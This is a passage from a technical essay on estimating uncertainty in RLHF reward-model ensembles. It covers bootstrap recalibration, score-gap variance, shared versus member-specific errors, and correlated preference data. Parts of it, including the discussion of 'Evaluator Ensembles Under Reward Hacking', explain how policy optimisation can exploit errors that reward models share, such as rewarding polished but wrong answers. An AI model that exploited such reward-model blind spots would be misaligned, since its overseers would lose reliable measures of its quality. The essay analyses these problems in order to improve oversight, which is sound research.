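Every step of the method can be applied to numerical ratings. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used three data sets to train reward models that predict quantiles, such as the rating that 10% of ratings should fall below. Each interval joins neighbouring bands between quantiles, and held-out ratings determine how many bands it needs to reach the stated coverage. The researchers chose this design because they think ensembles require too much computation to run during reinforcement learning.

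However, an interval of this kind covers the next rating, so it includes the rater's inconsistency. It may also describe the wrong rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that UltraFeedback, one of the three data sets, consists of AI-generated feedback. Intervals calibrated on it would show how an AI judge is likely to rate a response.

Repeated judgements of one pair come closer to a measurement. If k people judge the pair and a share s of them choose A, then ln(s / (1 − s)) estimates the gap, with a standard error of about 1 / √(k × s × (1 − s)). If seven out of ten people choose A, the estimate is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.69, which is too imprecise to be useful. For a true gap of 1.0, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 judgements, or 42 hours of work for one pair at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume.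 For a gap of 4, the same standard error would take about 5,700 judgements, because nearly all of them would be the same. The estimate is infinite when the judges are unanimous, which is a problem for small panels. Ten judges would all agree about 45% of the time if the true gap were 2.5.

The judges may also want different things. The review on human feedback raises the question of whether the target should be the preference of the average person, a subgroup or one individual. A gap estimated from a mixed panel may not hold for any one of its members.

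AI judges could supply graded answers cheaply. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary labels don't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference, and they suggest asking an AI judge for its confidence. The engineer can convert a stated confidence of 73% to a gap of 1.0 and use that to compute a residual. The intervals then depend on whether the AI judge's confidence matches human preferences.

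An engineer can also use a trained reward model as simulated ground truth. Gleave and Irving trained one, which they called the oracle, on all their human comparisons. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, with new labels drawn at random from the oracle's predicted probabilities. The oracle gives an exact reward gap for every pair. If it scores A 1.6 above B, and the out-of-bag members predict a gap of 1.0 with a spread of 0.4, the standardised residual is 1.5. Gleave and Irving used the oracle to check the ensemble's raw disagreement and did not compute a recalibration factor.

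Intervals calibrated this way cover the oracle's scores, so if the oracle overrates response D, the wrong but polished answer, an ensemble that overrates it equally will appear accurate. The simulated judges also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Real judges may not, and α would not account for any error that comes from the formula.

The remaining option keeps the human comparisons and checks predicted probabilities over groups of pairs. *RewardUQ* gives each preference probability a lower and an upper bound. Its calibration measure sorts pairs by upper bound and adds a penalty where people chose the response more often than that bound allows. It doesn't penalise wide bounds, so an ensemble that gave every pair a range from 0% to 100% would score perfectly. The measure can therefore detect a factor that is too small, but not one that is too large. *RewardUQ* fixes the factor in advance,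 at 2 for an ensemble of small heads, and uses a separate score to favour models that are both confident and right.

Binary choices carry some information about typical errors. If true gaps scatter around the predicted ones, preferences will lie closer to 50% than the predictions imply. For a predicted gap of 1.0, the expected share choosing A falls from 73.1% to 71.6% if the error has a standard deviation of 0.6. An engineer could therefore choose the α that makes the out-of-bag choices most likely, much as Palmer and colleagues did with measured errors. However, the difference is so small that it would take nearly 4,000 independent comparisons with this predicted gap for it to reach two standard errors. Scores that were all about 8% too far apart would have the same effect, so the chosen α would reflect that fault too.

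### Centring and scaling the members

Each member can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing any prediction. Suppose three members score A at 2.0, 5.1 and −1.0, and B at 1.0, 4.0 and −1.9. The gaps between A and B are nearly the same, at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 (standard deviation 0.1), even though the scores for A have a standard deviation of 3.05.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, points out that such constants make the minimum or median across members meaningless. It corrects this by adding a small training penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which pulls the mean reward of each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

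The engineer can also centre scores after training by subtracting each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt, or that member's average score over several such responses. A centred score is a gap, so its spread depends on the reference. If B is the reference, B's spread is zero by construction.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, checked whether additive constants explained the disagreement in their ensemble of ten reward models. The variance of the scores for preferred responses averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially between members, so constants could not fully explain the disagreement.

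Members can also differ in scale. If one member's gaps are all 1.5 times another's, both rank every pair identically, but when the member with smaller gaps predicts that 73% of judges will choose A, the other predicts 82%. Unlike the constant, the scale affects predictions, so part of this disagreement is real uncertainty about how often judges agree. Another part may depend on when training stopped, because if every judge in a resample prefers A to B, the training loss keeps falling however large the gap gets.

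Differences in scale between members make the spread grow in proportion to the gap. The highest-scoring responses then look the most uncertain, even if the members agree completely on the ranking. For best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, the engineer can divide each member's centred scores by their standard deviation over a common set of responses. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the scores must stay in their original units because β weighs reward against divergence. In that case, the engineer could fit one multiplier per member so that the member's probabilities match the choices in its out-of-bag comparisons.

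### The variance of a score gap

Folie and Hutchinson estimate the covariance between two outputs for one input. A reward model has one output and two inputs, A and B. They note that their derivations for the jackknife also cover two inputs, and the bootstrap formula extends in the same way. If s_A and s_B are the spreads of the two scores and ρ is their correlation across members, then

(spread of the gap)² = s_A² + s_B² − 2 × ρ × s_A × s_B.

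It is simpler to subtract B's score from A's within each member and take the standard deviation of the results. This gives the same number and removes each member's constant. Multiplying that standard deviation by α gives the calibrated standard deviation of the gap.

The correlation matters a great deal. The table uses assumed values of 1.0 for the predicted gap, 0.5 for the spread of A, 0.4 for the spread of B, and 1 for α.

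| Correlation ρ | Spread of the gap | Gap ± 2 spreads | Share of judges choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 60% to 83% |
| 0 | 0.64 | −0.3 to 2.3 | 43% to 91% |
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.8 to 2.8 | 31% to 94% |

*RewardUQ* computes its bounds without the correlation. It gives each response its own interval, then takes the top of A's interval minus the bottom of B's as the largest plausible gap, and the reverse as the smallest. With two spreads on either side, this reaches 2 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 1.8 from the predicted gap, as in the last row. The general reason is that

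(s_A + s_B)² = s_A² + s_B² + 2 × s_A × s_B,

which equals the squared spread of the gap only when ρ = −1. Joining separate bounds therefore gives the right width only if every member that overrates A underrates B in exact proportion. In all other cases the interval is too wide.

Wide bounds are safe in one sense, but recalibrating with a single α cannot correct their width for every pair of responses. The joined interval must be multiplied by 0.33 when ρ is 0.8 and by 0.71 when ρ is 0. Joined bounds exaggerate the uncertainty most when the errors on the two responses are strongly correlated. This is often the case when the responses share most of their content, because an ensemble member that overrates the shared content overrates both.

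Banerjee and colleagues make a different simplification in their theory, treating the errors for different responses as independent, so that all covariances are zero. If one ensemble member adds a constant to every score for a prompt, this assumption fails, because all the responses share that error. The constant doesn't change which policy scores best, because a policy that gains probability on one response loses the same amount on others. Under the independence assumption, however, it still adds to the variance of each response's score, and their method penalises the policy for it.

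The review on human feedback lists the variance of the gap as a common criterion for choosing which pair people should judge next. Statisticians have long had confidence intervals for gaps between items in a fixed set, such as players in a league. But the review describes valid inference as largely open for language models, which keep producing new responses.

### Several attributes of one response

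"Multivariate" can also mean several attributes of one response, such as helpfulness and safety. This case is closer to Folie and Hutchinson's original setting, where one model predicts several properties of the same material, so their covariance formula applies directly.

Developers often combine attributes in a weighted sum. With weights w_h and w_s and calibrated standard deviations σ_h and σ_s, the variance of the sum is

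w_h² × σ_h² + w_s² × σ_s² + 2 × w_h × w_s × ρ × σ_h × σ_s.

The last term now has a plus sign, so a positive correlation widens the interval for a sum but narrows the one for a gap. If both standard deviations are 1 and both weights are 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.89 when ρ = 0.6 and 0.45 when ρ = −0.6.

The correlation has a different effect when the developer sets a minimum for each score. Suppose a response has a predicted helpfulness of 7 and a predicted safety of 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer wants at least 8 for helpfulness and 5 for safety. The chance that the response meets both targets is about 16% if ρ is 0.6 and 9% if ρ is −0.6. Comparisons alone are not enough for this test, because "at least 5" requires a scale with a fixed zero. The developer would need ratings, or a target relative to a reference response, such as "at least as safe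 as the current answer".

Each ensemble member must learn all the attributes from a single resample. If an engineer trains one ensemble for helpfulness and another for safety on unrelated resamples and pairs their members arbitrarily, the correlation between the two scores across members will be close to zero whatever the true relationship. Errors in the labels may also be correlated, for example when a generous rater marks everything up. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which uses one shared model for a preference score and several attribute scores, assumes that noise in the preference labels is positively correlated with noise in the attribute labels. Disagreement between members may not reproduce this correlation, especially if each member averages over many raters.

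### How many members does calibration need?

Training 64 small random forest trees takes seconds, but training 64 large reward models is rarely practical. Hahami and colleagues give 3 to 10 members as typical. Ensembles this small leave few members for the out-of-bag step, because ordinary resampling leaves each comparison out of only about 37% of them. The last column gives the relative error of the estimated variance, calculated with Hahami and colleagues' formula √(2 / (K − 1)), where K is the average out-of-bag count rounded to a whole number.

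| Members | Average out-of-bag members per comparison | Comparisons with fewer than two | Relative error of the out-of-bag variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 39% | 141% |
| 8 | 2.9 | 14% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7% | 82% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 0.1% | 58% |
| 64 | 23.5 | almost none | 29% |

The engineer must drop comparisons with fewer than two out-of-bag members from the calibration. Comparisons with exactly two distort α, because the two predictions sometimes nearly coincide by chance, which makes the spread tiny and the standardised residual huge. If the errors were normal and the correct factor were 1, comparisons with two out-of-bag members would give α = 1.84 at the usual confidence level of 68.3%, while those with 24 would give α = 1.02.

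Gleave and Irving's way of resampling helps a little. For each member, it gives every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. With five members, the share of comparisons with fewer than two out-of-bag members falls from 39% to 19%, and with ten members it falls from 7% to 1%. But each member then learns from only about 50% of the comparisons, instead of 63% with the standard bootstrap.

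### Cheaper ensembles and a shared base

Most of a reward model's size comes from its underlying language model, which the members of an ensemble can share. Banerjee and colleagues' reward model takes up 9.34 GB, so ten separate copies would need about 90 GB. They trained one copy, froze everything except its final layer, and added nine more final layers, called heads. Each head has 2,048 weights, and one pass through the model produces all ten scores. The first model took 51 hours to train on four graphics processors, and the heads took another 7 hours. At that rate, training 64 separate models on the same machine would take 136 days. Using 64 heads instead would require only about 131,000 weights for the heads in total.

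This design would make the out-of-bag errors too small, and therefore α too small. The shared layers had already learned from the comparisons before the heads were added, so a head that leaves out a comparison still uses features shaped by it. The base must therefore never have trained on the comparisons used for calibration. Since *RewardUQ* found that frozen bases work better if they are already tuned for reward modelling, the engineer would want one tuned on separate preference data.

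Banerjee and colleagues trained all their heads on the same comparisons. With the features fixed, fitting a head is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution if there is a small penalty on large weights. Heads trained for long enough on the same comparisons would all reach that solution and give the same predictions, even if data were scarce. Resampling the comparisons for each head gives each a different best solution, so the spread in their predictions reflects the data.

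*RewardUQ* tests two richer designs, one with 20 heads that are each a small neural network and one with eight LoRA adapters. The adapters are small sets of trainable weights added throughout the frozen model, so each member can alter the features as well as the final score. *POETS* (2026) combines adapters with resampling in an ensemble of policies. It multiplies each example's weight by a random whole number that averages 1 and is zero about 37% of the time, as in an ordinary bootstrap. These random weights were important for keeping the members diverse, and larger adapters also increased diversity.

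Even so, members that share a base inherit its mistakes. If the base's features do not distinguish a correct explanation of why the sky is blue from the claim that it reflects the sea, no head can score the first higher for being correct. This adds to the shared error, which an ensemble cannot remove, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also points out.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how shared training affects disagreement between ensemble members. They trained small language models together for part of their training, then trained them separately on data in different orders. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. LoRA members separate only after the whole of pretraining, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that LoRA ensembles are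 much less diverse than ensembles of models trained separately from the start.

The same study found that disagreement revealed a larger share of the total error as models grew. In ensembles of separately trained models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by only about 17% to 37%, while the error that disagreement could not reveal fell faster. But these models predicted text, and a reward model's shared errors may also come from its judges. A larger model would not correct those errors.

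Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every layer of each member of the ensemble, but they still suspected that starting from one pretrained model made the members too similar. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead. That would reduce the errors that come from a shared base, but each member would probably be a less accurate reward model.

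## Does disagreement within an ensemble track reward-model error?

The recalibration factor α multiplies every spread by the same number, so it can lengthen error bars that are too short on average, but it cannot help if the ensemble members' disagreement does not track their error. In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether reward models disagree most where their errors are largest.

The experiment used human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, 92,858 for training and 50,719 for testing. The main reward model had 417 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and agreed with the human judges on about 62% of the test pairs. The ensemble members shared one pretrained model, but each had its own randomly initialised final layer and was trained on its own random half of the training comparisons.

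The average predictions were well calibrated, but calibration does not measure the error on any single pair. Gleave and Irving measured that error as the distance between the ensemble's prediction and that of their oracle, the reward model that stood in for the judges. They ranked the pairs by this error and by the variance between members' predictions, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42.

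Resampling made little difference. Ensembles with it generally had slightly higher correlations than ensembles without it, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

Gleave and Irving extrapolated that thousands of members might give adequate estimates, but part of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may come from measuring the same disagreement more precisely. Hahami and colleagues' formula gives a relative error of 100% for a variance estimated from 3 members and 22% for one estimated from 42. If this added precision is the main reason for the rise, 42 members already provide most of the benefit.

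A correlation of 0.36 also doesn't show that the error bars are poor, because even perfect error bars predict only the typical size of an error. Suppose half the pairs have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the spread identifies the two halves perfectly. A pair from the more uncertain half will have a larger error than a pair from the other half only 70% of the time, and the rank correlation between spread and error will be 0.35. If the standard deviations are 1 and 4, the correlation rises to 0.60. A value of 0.36 could therefore come from excellent error bars on pairs with similar uncertainty, or from poor error bars on pairs whose uncertainty varies a lot.

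Gleave and Irving also tested the estimates in active learning, where a program chooses which comparisons people should judge. At each step the program drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for one, until it had 4,096 labels. One rule chose the comparison with the largest variance between members. Another picked a member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. A third ignored disagreement and chose the comparison whose prediction was closest to 50%. None of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

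The third rule probably failed because judges often disagree about pairs near 50%, and more labels would not change that. The variance rule's failure matters more, because a similar rule had saved labels in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks in earlier work. But the experiment covered only one task, and if all comparisons between summaries are about equally informative, no rule could beat random choice.

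### A broader comparison of methods

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, using base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Two were ensembles, one of small heads and one of LoRA adapters, in which every member trained on all the comparisons. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single model 20 times, randomly switching off different parts of its final features each time. The fourth has one linear head and computes uncertainty from a formula that gives a wide error bar when the training comparisons contain little information about a response's features.

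The training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the test set was RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. For base models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the calibration error was below 0.1 for the predicted preferences and below 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds. The error of the bounds stayed below 0.04 in most other configurations, but rose sharply for the small heads on a general-purpose base model with 32 billion parameters.

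The low figures for the bounds are weak evidence, because the bounds are usually too wide and this measure does not penalise excess width. An ensemble could score well even if its disagreement was barely related to its errors.

The researchers ranked the methods with a separate score. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and T_c and F_c of these are confident, the score is

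T_c / (T + 0.2 × F) − F_c / (F + 0.2 × T).

By this measure, the linear head scored best in most settings but worse than the small heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest training set. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for methods that keep the base frozen.

The score depends on both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Suppose a reward model is right on 80 of 100 pairs and is confident about a random 50, of which it gets 40 right and 10 wrong. It scores 0.20. A second model that is right on 90 pairs and is also confident about a random 50 scores 0.31, although confidence is unrelated to correctness in both models. A better base model could therefore raise the score by improving accuracy alone, and *RewardUQ* found that base models tuned for reward modelling gave more accurate predictions.

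*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the side effects of training a policy. Its results therefore describe responses in a fixed benchmark, none of which came from a policy optimised against the reward models being tested.

### Why resampling adds little to deep ensembles

Gleave and Irving's finding that resampling hardly helped is consistent with earlier work on deep ensembles, which are groups of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights and with the examples in different orders. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) gave every network the full training set, because neural networks usually improve with more data, and found that random starting weights and example order provided enough randomness for good results.

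Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found no benefit from resampling, even after adjusting for the fact that each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights may already provide most of the disagreement that resampling could add. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reports that networks that start from different random weights end up at entirely different solutions, whereas different points along one training run give similar predictions.

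In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much each source contributes. For most tasks, they created 25 reweighted versions of the training data and trained 25 networks on each, 625 in all. Differences between networks trained on the same version come from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Differences between the averages for each version come from resampling. The last column is calculated from the ratio in the third.

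| Task | Training examples | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Share due to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, trained from scratch | 50,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| ImageNet images, trained from scratch | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 77% |
| News topics, fine-tuned language model | 120,000 | 0.37 | 73% |
| Skin lesions, small network on frozen features | 900 | 0.66 | 60% |

Resampling contributes more in the tasks in the last two rows, which are the most similar to reward modelling. In all four tasks, an ordinary deep ensemble reproduced the seed part of the uncertainty well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 across test inputs. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty.

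However, the larger part of the disagreement need not be the larger part of the error. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the variance of an average of M networks trained on the same data as

data variance + seed variance / M.

In a simulation based on measurements of concrete, the estimated data variance was 6.02 and the estimated seed variance was 6.45. Averaging five networks cuts the seed's contribution to 1.29 but leaves the data's contribution at 6.02, which is 82% of the remaining variance. Disagreement between the networks reflects the seed variance, most of which averaging removes, and not the data variance.

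Resampling reveals the data variance, but in Sluijterman and colleagues' tests the ordinary bootstrap often increased the typical error by about 20%, because each network saw fewer distinct examples. The coverage of its confidence intervals also varied widely from input to input. They instead train each network on all the data, save a copy partway through, and repeat the last 30% of training on new target values simulated from the network's own predictions. The change in the predictions estimates the data variance. This method gave better-calibrated confidence intervals than a plain deep ensemble on seven of eight data sets, with 30% more training. However, it is designed for numerical targets, where the network also predicts the noise level.

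The balance also depends on the amount of data. On a protein data set, Sluijterman and colleagues found that data variance was the larger part with fewer than 5,000 training examples and remained substantial well beyond that. This agrees with the high ratio for the 900 skin-lesion images. A developer with a few thousand comparisons from medical experts would therefore have more reason to resample than one with a million comparisons from the public.

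Resampling may still be useful for reward models, for two further reasons. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) found, in theory and in experiments, that it helps when some inputs have much noisier labels than others. Preference data fit that description, since Gleave and Irving observed that disagreement between judges varied greatly from pair to pair. The 2022 paper also reports that, on images with 1% random labels, resampling helped larger ensembles when the test scored predictions for several images together. Best-of-n ranks many responses to one prompt, so it too depends on how prediction errors are related across responses.

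The other reason applies to linear heads on a frozen base, which need resampling to disagree at all once they are fully trained.

Larger models may disagree less whichever method the developer chooses. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that disagreement collapses as models grow, and suggests that a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. The smaller spread is a problem if the errors that all members share remain, but α can rescale it if the errors shrink in proportion.

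### What averaging removes and what disagreement shows

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple account of these shared errors. Suppose each member's scores have already been centred, so that no member adds its own constant for a prompt. The score that member j gives a response is then

score_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the true quality, c is the error that all members share on this response, and u_j is the error specific to member j. Suppose c and the u_j are independent and average to zero, with variance C for the shared error and U for each member-specific error.

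Averaging B members shrinks only the member-specific part, so the error of their average score has variance

C + U / B.

Subtracting the average from each member's score cancels c, so the expected squared spread is simply U.

Disagreement can therefore be lower when the error is larger. If C is 1.2 and U is 0.2, five members have a typical spread of 0.45, and the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1.11. If C is zero and U is 1, the spread rises to 1.0 and the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.45.

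The split into C and U also helps interpret Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36. With 42 members, member-specific errors contribute only U/42 to the variance of the average, so nearly all the remaining error is shared. Disagreement can then predict the error only to the extent that C tends to be larger where U is larger. The correlation suggests that this is true to some degree.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give an example where disagreement does not track error. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right, with almost no noise on the left. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, made all the networks smooth over the oscillations, so they made the same errors there and disagreed little. Each network also predicted a noise level, which was far too high on the left because it included the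 network's systematic error. A user would have wrongly concluded that the data there were noisy and that the model had little left to learn.

### Scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Cleverer statistics on the scores would not solve this. Afrin and Shihab prove it in a few lines. Take any function h of the prompt and response that averages to zero over the responses to a prompt. Now suppose the true quality is q + h instead of q, and the shared error is c − h instead of c. The score of member j becomes

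(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j,

which is the same as before. Every score is unchanged, and so is every quantity that anyone could compute from the scores, including the spread. Yet the shared error differs by h, which could be anything.

For example, suppose three members score response D, the wrong but polished explanation of why the sky is blue, at 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. The spread of these scores is 0.2 whatever the response's true quality. If its true quality is 3.0 on this scale, the errors are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, but if it is −0.5, the errors are 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7.

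To tell the two apart, a developer needs either information from outside the ensemble, such as a fresh human judgement or an automatic check of the answer, or an assumption about how the errors behave, such as that only one member is sensitive to neat headings. The result applies to errors that vary between responses, not to constants that raise all the scores for a prompt.

### How many judges is an ensemble worth?

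The effective size of an ensemble is the number of judges with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. It equals the error variance of a typical member divided by the error variance of the average. If all members have the same error variance and κ is the correlation between the errors of two members, then

effective size = B / (1 + (B − 1) × κ).

Four members with unrelated errors have an effective size of 4, and four with identical errors have an effective size of 1.

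Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective size of panels of existing reward models that scored responses from two small language models. They used a reward model outside the panels as the measure of true quality. A panel of four judges, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, had an effective size of 1.56 for one language model and 1.49 for the other. Pairs of DeBERTa judges had effective sizes between 1.09 and 1.16, so the second judge added very little.

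These figures imply a correlation κ of about 0.52 to 0.56 in the panel of four. As B grows, the effective size approaches 1/κ, so even an unlimited number of judges with such correlations would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Members of a bootstrap ensemble usually share a base model and most of their training data, so their errors are probably even more correlated.

However, the audit covers only one panel of four and gives no confidence intervals for the effective sizes. Both pairs came from the same model family, so the results cannot show whether combining different families helps. Using a reward model to measure quality is a more serious problem.

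### Measuring error against an imperfect standard

Suppose the stand-in for true quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, equals q + η, where η is its own error. Subtracting it from a member's score gives

score_j − anchor = c + u_j − η.

The term −η is the same for every member, so it looks exactly like shared error. If η is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it raises the apparent shared variance from C to C + τ² and leaves the disagreement unchanged. A noisy anchor therefore makes an ensemble look more redundant than it is.

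Correcting for the anchor's noise can raise the effective size a lot. For the first language model in the audit, the average of the four judges had an apparent error variance of 1.09, which implies about 1.70 for a typical judge. If the anchor's noise had a variance of 0.5, subtracting it from both would raise the effective size from 1.56 to 2.0. If the noise variance were 0.8, the effective size would be 3.1.

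An anchor can also make the panel look more reliable than it is. If the anchor overrates neat headings just as the panel does, η is similar to c, and the subtraction removes part of the shared error. Since the anchor in the audit was itself a reward model, the figure of 1.5 could be too low or too high.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two anchors with independent errors η₁ and η₂. Let ē be the error of the ensemble's average. Instead of squaring one measured error, multiply the two measured errors together and average over many responses:

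average of (ē − η₁) × (ē − η₂) = variance of ē.

The other products average to zero if the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to ē. In a simulation with four judges, the true variance was 0.625. One anchor with a noise variance of 1.0 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

Suitable anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both had measured quality well on the open-ended prompts, the correlation should have been positive. On mathematics problems a program can check the final answer, so that check is one anchor without error. Open-ended writing, where developers most need reward models, has no such check. Two separate groups of human judges would make unrelated careless mistakes but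 might still share a taste for headings, and the product would then count that taste as ensemble error.

Afrin and Shihab use the variance to bound how much a search over many responses can exploit the ensemble's errors, but proving that the variance is small also takes a lot of data. On mathematics problems, 80 pairs of responses typically gave an estimate of 0.017, but a guaranteed upper limit required adding about 0.61 for sampling error. They calculate that shrinking this margin to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

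### Can recalibration absorb the shared error?

A defender of the recalibrated bootstrap can reply that the method uses measured values as well as scores, which gives it the outside information that the proof requires. Folie and Hutchinson compute α by comparing out-of-bag predictions with these values. If all members make the same mistake on the training examples, the residuals are large and α rises.

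The two variances show how far this reply goes. For normal errors and an exact measure of quality, the correct factor is the standard deviation of the ensemble's error divided by the typical spread:

α = √((C + U/B) / U) = √(C/U + 1/B).

With five members, C = 0.3 and U = 0.2, this gives √1.7, or about 1.30. In practice α is somewhat larger because the out-of-bag calculation averages fewer members than the full ensemble, but the difference is small with dozens of members.

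The formula depends on C and U only through their ratio. The table shows the effect of computing α = 1.30 from the inputs in the second row and then using it for other inputs. The values in the last column assume the spread is known exactly.

| Shared variance C | Member-specific variance U | Typical spread | Standard deviation of the error | Factor needed | Coverage of a "95%" interval with α = 1.30 |
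|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 85% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 2.49 | 70% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 95% |

In the last row, both variances are four times as large as in the second row. The error and the spread both double, so the intervals remain correct. In the second-to-last row, only the shared variance is four times as large. The needed factor rises to 2.49, and the supposed 95% interval misses the true value about 30% of the time. The engineer could not detect this from the ensemble's output, because the first four rows all have the same spread.

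A single α therefore works for individual inputs only if C/U is stable, and some evidence suggests that it can be stable for ordinary inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues estimated both parts of the variance in four simulations, and for five networks their estimates imply factors between 0.89 and 1.07. But these factors are averages over each data set's inputs and leave out bias. The study also found that the networks sometimes shared a large bias on individual inputs, which gave the confidence intervals low coverage.

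The ratio may also differ systematically between topics. If a reward model is trained on many comparisons about cooking and few about tax law, the ensemble members may share more error on tax law, and an α that reflects mostly cooking would be too small for tax law. An engineer can check this by computing α separately for each topic, provided each has enough examples and a usable measure of the true score gap.

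Recalibration also accounts only for errors that conflict with the labels. If the judges who made the comparisons preferred neat headings to correct explanations, the ensemble's errors on such responses agree with the labels, so α does not rise. This bias is the function h in the proof. A developer who wants α to account for it needs labels from more careful judges or from an automatic check.

The ratio is least likely to be stable for inputs unlike the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks that predict what happens next in a simulated environment. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations that arose while a policy carried out its task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random, which is too small to establish any relationship. A follow-up experiment changed the starting situations and the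 later actions separately, and disagreement tracked error less well as either moved further from the training data. These networks are not reward models, but they have the same weakness because all five learned from the same data. If disagreement no longer tracks error, multiplying it by a larger α only widens the intervals for accurate and inaccurate predictions alike.

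## Where does resampling comparisons as if they were independent go wrong?

A bootstrap resample stands in for a fresh training set. Resampling individual measurements works for alloys if the engineer made and tested each alloy separately. Preference comparisons are grouped, because one person judges hundreds of pairs and one prompt often supplies several. If a developer collected the data again, the people and prompts would change. Resampling individual comparisons keeps almost the same people and prompts, so it understates how different the reward model might have been with new data.

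### What comparisons have in common

Many comparisons share a response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes having annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Four ranked responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. An annotator who misreads one response may misjudge every pair that contains it.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a larger data set of this kind, with 63,967 prompts, four responses to each, and 340,025 comparisons. GPT-4 was the only annotator and scored all four responses to a prompt together. If the errors in the four scores are unrelated and equally large, the errors in the gaps A − B and A − C have a correlation of 0.5, because both include the error in A's score. Only three of the six gaps between four scores are independent, and the rest can be calculated from them. For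 example, A − C is the sum of A − B and B − C. The 340,025 comparisons therefore contain at most about 192,000 independent gaps. *RewardUQ* used a version with about 62,000 comparisons, or roughly one per prompt, which leaves out most of the pairs but largely avoids this overlap.

Comparisons by one person also share that person's habits. For Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, crowdworkers chatted with a language model, chose between two responses at each turn and continued from the one they chose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about four comparisons per conversation, so later comparisons contain text from earlier ones. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, and if one of these 20 people had a habit like that, it could affect thousands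 of comparisons.

Gleave and Irving used comparisons of Reddit summaries that other researchers had collected. Those researchers usually asked for only one label per comparison, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). When two annotators judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so part of the disagreement was random error. Another part may come from consistent differences in what people consider a good summary, which would not average out over a person's many comparisons as random errors do.

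Later comparisons can also depend on earlier ones. The final reward model for the Reddit summaries used 64,709 comparisons, collected in several rounds. In about 24,000 of them (37%), at least one summary came from a policy optimised against an earlier reward model. If the first annotators had judged differently, the later annotators would have seen different summaries.

### Why α does not correct the problem

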